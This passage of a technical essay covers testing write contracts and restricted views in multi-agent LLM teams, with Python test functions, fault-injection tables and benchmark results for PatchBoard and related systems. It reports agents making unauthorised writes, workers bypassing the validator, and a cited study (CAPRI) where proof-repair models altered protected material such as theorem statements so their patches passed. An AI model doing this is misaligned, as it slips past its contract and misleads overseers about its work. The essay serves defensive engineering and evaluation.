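CLAIM = r"/claims/(c[0-9]+)/(text|replaces|status)"

def extractor_kept_to_contract(before, after):
    for path, kind in changes(before, after).items():
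        hit = re.fullmatch(CLAIM, path)
        if not hit or kind != "create":
            return False
        claim, member = hit.groups()
        if claim in before["claims"]:
            return False
        if (member == "status" and
                after["claims"][claim]["status"] != "unverified"):
            return False
    return True
```

The function permits a new status only if it is "unverified", the value the validator supplies. The test calls the function after every patch, including rejected ones, which must leave the state unchanged. If the function returns `False`, the patch that caused the failure can become a permanent case in the first table.

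Some faults appear only after more than one patch. For example, the extractor could create c99 and then add it again with different text. The generator should therefore produce sequences as well as single patches. About half of its patches should be valid, because otherwise most sequences never get past the test state. `changes` doesn't detect empty objects and arrays, so the test must also run the schema check on every committed state.

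### Changing a hidden field

The read test puts Sterling's condition of observation confinement into practice. It changes a field that a role can't read, builds the role's view again, and compares the two views character by character:

```python
from copy import deepcopy

def exposed(role, state, hidden, view_for, put):
    normal = view_for(role, state)
    found = set()
    for path, values in hidden.items():
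        for value in values:
            changed = deepcopy(state)
            put(changed, path, value)
            if view_for(role, changed) != normal:
                found.add(path)
    return found
```

For the verifier, `hidden` would map `/report` to an empty text and a very long one, and `/claims/c7/status` to each of the three statuses. The function `put` writes the value directly, without running the validator. A correct system returns an empty set.

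The test includes the very long report because length can also leak information. If the validator counted hidden fields toward the size limit, a longer report would push a passage out of the verifier's view, even though the verifier saw none of the report's text. The comparison should cover the complete prompt, including handles, summaries, rejection messages and the order of items. The same pair of states can also test each tool. For example, the verifier's search tool should return identical results for both. Refusals under a rule that uses hidden values, such as a shared budget, will differ between the states, so a person has to decide which differences to accept.

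Searching the workers' output for hidden values is also useful, but less exact than comparing views. Bai and Cai used a program to flag possible matches, then had GPT-5-mini decide which of them disclosed something. With restricted views, the few leaks this method still reported came from one medical case, in which the model named a possible diagnosis that wasn't in its view but matched one in a hidden field. Comparing views distinguishes such a guess from a leak, which searching the output can't do.

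### Faults in a running system

The first three tests call the validator and the view builder directly, so they can't detect a worker that bypasses them. Detecting one requires running the team of workers and deliberately injecting faults. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, timing-dependent or unsafe to wait for in a live system. It also names tools for injecting faults into agent systems. AgentChaos alters an LLM's responses, while Seyedghorban and colleagues inject faults at the boundaries between agents, tools and models and trace the run.

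For the fact-checking team, these faults would cover the main mechanisms:

| Injected fault | Correct behaviour | Sign of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A patch that resets c7 replaces the extractor's response | The validator rejects it at the write list | The status of c7 changes |
| The writer's response arrives after a new verdict | The validator rejects it and sends a fresh view | The report contradicts the verdict |
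| A verifier crashes after reserving c7 | Another verifier gets the claim when the time limit passes | c7 stays "unverified" until the run ends |
| The validator crashes during a commit | After the restart, the state and the log agree | The state's hash differs from the last one in the log |
| A worker's tool writes to the database directly | The database refuses the connection | The state changes without a log entry |
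| The extractor repeats a forbidden patch | The validator intervenes at its threshold | Calls continue until the budget runs out |

Timing faults are easier to reproduce with saved patches. One of the checks in Bai and Cai's system applies two patches in both orders to copies of the same state and compares the results. If the results differ, the team needs a rule for which patch to apply first. The result holds only for that state. Because the patches are saved, the check also can't show whether the second worker would have written a different patch after seeing the first worker's change.

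Their system can avoid some of these trials by comparing declared paths. Two steps are independent if they write to separate parts of the state and neither reads what the other writes, where a field and its parent count as the same part. If every pair of steps in a group is independent, the steps produce the same final state in any order. Checking five steps this way takes 10 comparisons instead of 120 trial runs. The proof assumes that each worker runs once, always returns the same output for the same input, and has no effects outside its declared fields. Retries break these assumptions, so most live teams can use the comparison only to decide which pairs to test.

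### Replaying the log against the contracts

An auditor can replay the log after the injected faults and after ordinary runs. A mismatched hash suggests that a change bypassed the validator or that the log has a gap.

The replay applies whatever the validator accepted, so matching hashes don't show that the validator made the right decisions. The auditor should also run `changes` on the states before and after each accepted patch and compare the changed leaves with the hand-written table. If the replayed state matches but the extractor has replaced a status, the fault is in the contract or the validator.

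*CAPRI* (2026) shows that checking only whether a task succeeded can miss contract violations. It tested models that repair proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In some conditions, a model could edit the whole file, although its contract covered only one proof. Some of the patches that passed had changed protected material, such as the statement to be proved. Without the original files, the contract and a list of differences, these patches would have looked like ordinary successes. When the model could return only the body of a proof, it could not make such changes.

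### PatchBoard's fault injection

Zhang and colleagues injected faults into PatchBoard and into two simpler systems that also share a record, a plain blackboard and a structured one in JSON. Each system received 200 faults of each type. The first four rows give the share of faults that entered the committed state, so lower is better. The last row gives the share of repetitive runs that the system stopped, so higher is better:

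| Fault | Plain blackboard | Structured blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong path or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorised write | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Repetitive run stopped | 12% | 39% | 96% |

The middle column contains the best argument for write lists. Adding structure removed most of the malformed updates, but more than half of the unauthorised writes still got through. An unauthorised write can be well formed, like the extractor's patch that reset the status of c7, so checking its form won't catch it.

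A worker can still write a false claim to a field it is allowed to change. PatchBoard accepted 86 of 200 false claims (95% interval 36% to 50%), while the structured blackboard accepted 132 (59% to 72%), so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The write list can't explain the improvement, because the validator doesn't check whether claims are true. PatchBoard's verifier is a more likely cause.

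PatchBoard also failed to stop 8 of the 200 repetitive runs. Zhang and colleagues give no cause, but the validator could have missed cycles longer than its window of three states.

### What zero out of 200 means

Observing no failures in 200 trials doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were p, and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The largest p for which that chance is still 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

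p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

Zhang and colleagues use two-sided Wilson intervals for their fault rates. With no failures in n trials, the upper end of that interval is:

z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / 203.84 ≈ 1.9%

Here z is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence, so the result is compatible with up to roughly one in every 50 to 70 attempted unauthorised writes succeeding.

This calculation treats the injected faults as a random sample of the faults that a real team would produce. But the validator is ordinary code that returns the same result whenever it receives the same patch, state and contract, so submitting one forbidden patch 200 times tests no more than submitting it once. The test's value depends on how many different ways the 200 patches broke the contract.

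As in Kanchi's test of a code check, the validator refuses exactly what the experiment counts, so any result other than zero would have meant a bug. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* calls its own similar evaluation a functional-correctness evaluation, because its check rejects bad input by construction. Having a model produce the input still tests whether the check holds for what models actually send. But the zero result doesn't cover a forbidden value inside a permitted object, or a tool with its own database password, unless someone injects those faults as well.

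The 68% and 52% measure what happened to forbidden writes that the researchers inserted, not how often workers attempt such writes.

### Success on household tasks

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on whole tasks using ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. They ran each system five times on each of 126 games, 21 from each of six task types, for 630 episodes per system. An episode counted as successful if the agent reached the goal within 20 steps.

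The experiment compared PatchBoard with a LangGraph workflow and with Flock, an open-source framework whose agents communicate through a blackboard. All three used Qwen-plus at temperature 0, with the same observations, available actions and time limit.

| System | Successful episodes | Success rate | Tokens per success | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 533 | 84.6% | 45,500 | 38,500 |
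| Flock | 388 | 61.6% | 64,200 | 39,500 |
| LangGraph | 194 | 30.8% | 368,300 | 113,400 |

The last column multiplies tokens per success by the success rate to give tokens per episode. PatchBoard and Flock used nearly the same number of tokens per episode, so PatchBoard used fewer tokens per success than Flock almost entirely because it succeeded more often. LangGraph used almost three times as many tokens per episode and succeeded least often.

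Chance doesn't explain the differences. Five runs of one game are not fully independent, especially at temperature 0, so 630 episodes contain less information than 630 separate games would. But even if each game counted only once, the 95% interval for PatchBoard would be about 77% to 90%, and the one for Flock about 53% to 70%.

### How much of the gain comes from contracts

The three teams differed in much more than their permissions. PatchBoard had a planner, an actor and a verifier, with a repair step for rejected actions. Flock had a planner and an executor, but no separate role to check an action before the agent carried it out. A wrong action uses up one of 20 steps, so a verifier alone could raise the success rate. The LangGraph team had a critic, but a supervisor coordinated it and two other agents through tool calls. Each episode had a 60-second limit, so slow coordination, rather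 than bad decisions, may have caused some of LangGraph's failures.

The two blackboards from the fault tests are a fairer comparison, because all their workers also share a common record. On the same episodes, both solved fewer than PatchBoard. The plain blackboard also cost far more per success, though the gap was smaller for the structured one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that validation and write contracts add something beyond shared memory. The comparison supports this for PatchBoard's controls as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the write lists, restricted views, schema checks and rules that stop repetitive runs each contribute.

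An ablation that removed only the write lists would measure their effect. Zhang and colleagues report large drops from removing view slicing and from removing the patch and schema interface, and only smaller effects otherwise. Without the patch and schema interface, tokens per success more than doubled. But removing this interface probably disables the write lists too, since a write list needs patches with paths, so this result doesn't isolate the lists' effect. If the write lists were among the components with smaller effects, they mattered less on this task than view slicing or the interface. The ablation didn't measure their separate effect if nobody removed them on their own.

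There is reason to expect a small effect on ALFWorld, because the benchmark scores whether the worker completes a task, such as putting an apple on a table, and most of the work is choosing the next action. An overwritten field can affect the score only if it leads to a wrong action, and the success rate doesn't show how often that happened.

The advantage of generated schemas over fixed ones suggests that the design of the record is another cause. Generated schemas also lowered the cost per success, even with the Architect's own call included. The evidence covers only one model and six types of task, so it remains open whether the Architect would also beat a schema that an expert had written for one well-understood workflow. The fact-checking team has such a workflow, and a fixed record would also let the team reuse the same tests for every article.

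The cost of the controls is easier to establish. Zhang and colleagues' full token breakdown for the household task with the apple is:

| Purpose | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions | 26,100 | 65% |
| Planning | 6,200 | 15% |
| Writing the blueprint | 2,800 | 7% |
| Verification | 2,400 | 6% |
| Repairs and retries | 2,300 | 6% |
| Schema fragments, views and patch instructions | 600 | 1.5% |

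The blueprint, schema fragments, views and patch instructions together use 3,400 tokens, or about 8%. A team that wrote its contracts by hand would avoid most of that. The validator uses no tokens, but someone has to build and maintain it. Zhang and colleagues recommend the design mainly where auditing and state integrity are central. To save tokens, they suggest making fewer or shorter action calls.

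### Questions that need evidence

ALFWorld has clear states and an exact test of success. Zhang and colleagues also ran 240 examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several documents. HotpotQA is much closer to fact-checking, because workers in both pass on claims that need evidence.

PatchBoard's advantage disappeared on this task. The three systems had similar answer accuracy, and Flock had the lowest rate of unsupported claims even though it has no write contracts. Zhang and colleagues present this result as a limit of their method. It is consistent with the fault tests, where 43% of false claims passed. In both cases, the bad claims were well formed and came from workers with permission to write them.

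For a fact-checking team, HotpotQA is the better guide to how contracts will affect accuracy. Contracts keep the verdict on c7 from disappearing, but the collector still has to find the city record and the verifier still has to read it correctly.

### A comparison that separates views from write checks

Bai and Cai tested a similar design of their own, so their results don't replicate PatchBoard's. Their experiment does have a comparison that PatchBoard's lacks, because it turns restricted views and checks on patches on and off separately. The checks cover write lists, workflow stages, schemas, sources and invariants together. Each combination ran ten times on all 46 cases, and GPT-5-mini scored the content of the accepted results from 0 to 1:

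| View | Checks on patches | GPT-5-mini: content | GPT-5-mini: tokens per run | Mistral 7B: content | Mistral 7B: tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | None | 0.925 | 818 | 0.862 | 986 |
| Full state | All | 0.928 | 827 | 0.916 | 1,010 |
| Restricted | Well-formed patches only | 0.928 | 718 | 0.837 | 824 |
| Restricted | All | 0.927 | 719 | 0.884 | 829 |

The checks made no measurable difference to content with GPT-5-mini, but they raised the score by about 0.05 under either view with the weaker Mistral 7B. Only accepted results received a score, so part of that rise may come from rejecting bad patches rather than from better work.

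Restricting the view without the write check left the number of forbidden writes accepted from GPT-5-mini unchanged and lowered Mistral 7B's only from 9 per round to 8, so it did not replace the check. The restricted view accounted for the token savings, which were about 12% with GPT-5-mini.

These results suggest that a strong model gains little quality from write checks on short, separate cases. They can't show what happens over a long run, where later workers build on an overwritten field.

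### Measuring the effect in a team's own system

A team can measure the effect of write lists by running the same tasks in two modes. In one, the validator enforces the lists. In the other, it records which patches the lists would have blocked but commits them anyway. Models, prompts, views and all other checks have to stay the same. The second mode should run only on test data, because the patches it commits can do real damage.

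Teams can also use the recording mode to estimate how much enforcement could improve the success rate. Suppose forbidden writes occur in 5% of runs and spoil the result in 40% of those. Enforcement can then raise the success rate by at most 0.05 × 0.40, or two percentage points. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 83% to 85%, a team needs more than 5,000 runs in each mode, compared with about 900 for a rise from 80% to 85%. Running both modes on the same tasks reduces these numbers somewhat, but most teams still won't be able to measure a small effect on the success rate.

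Counting the damage directly takes far fewer runs. In the fact-checking team, the log shows every verdict that disappeared or changed without a verifier's patch, and a person can check whether this made the final report wrong. The same person should read a sample of the rejected patches, because the list may also block useful corrections, which a count of prevented overwrites doesn't include.

The number of rejections is a poor measure by itself. Of Bai and Cai's 46 cases, 24 were meant to end in a rejection. In these cases, the validator rejected 6 of Mistral 7B's patches per round when the model could see the full state, but only 3 when its view was restricted and the checks stayed the same. Unable to see the hidden values, the model had often invented other text that broke no rule.
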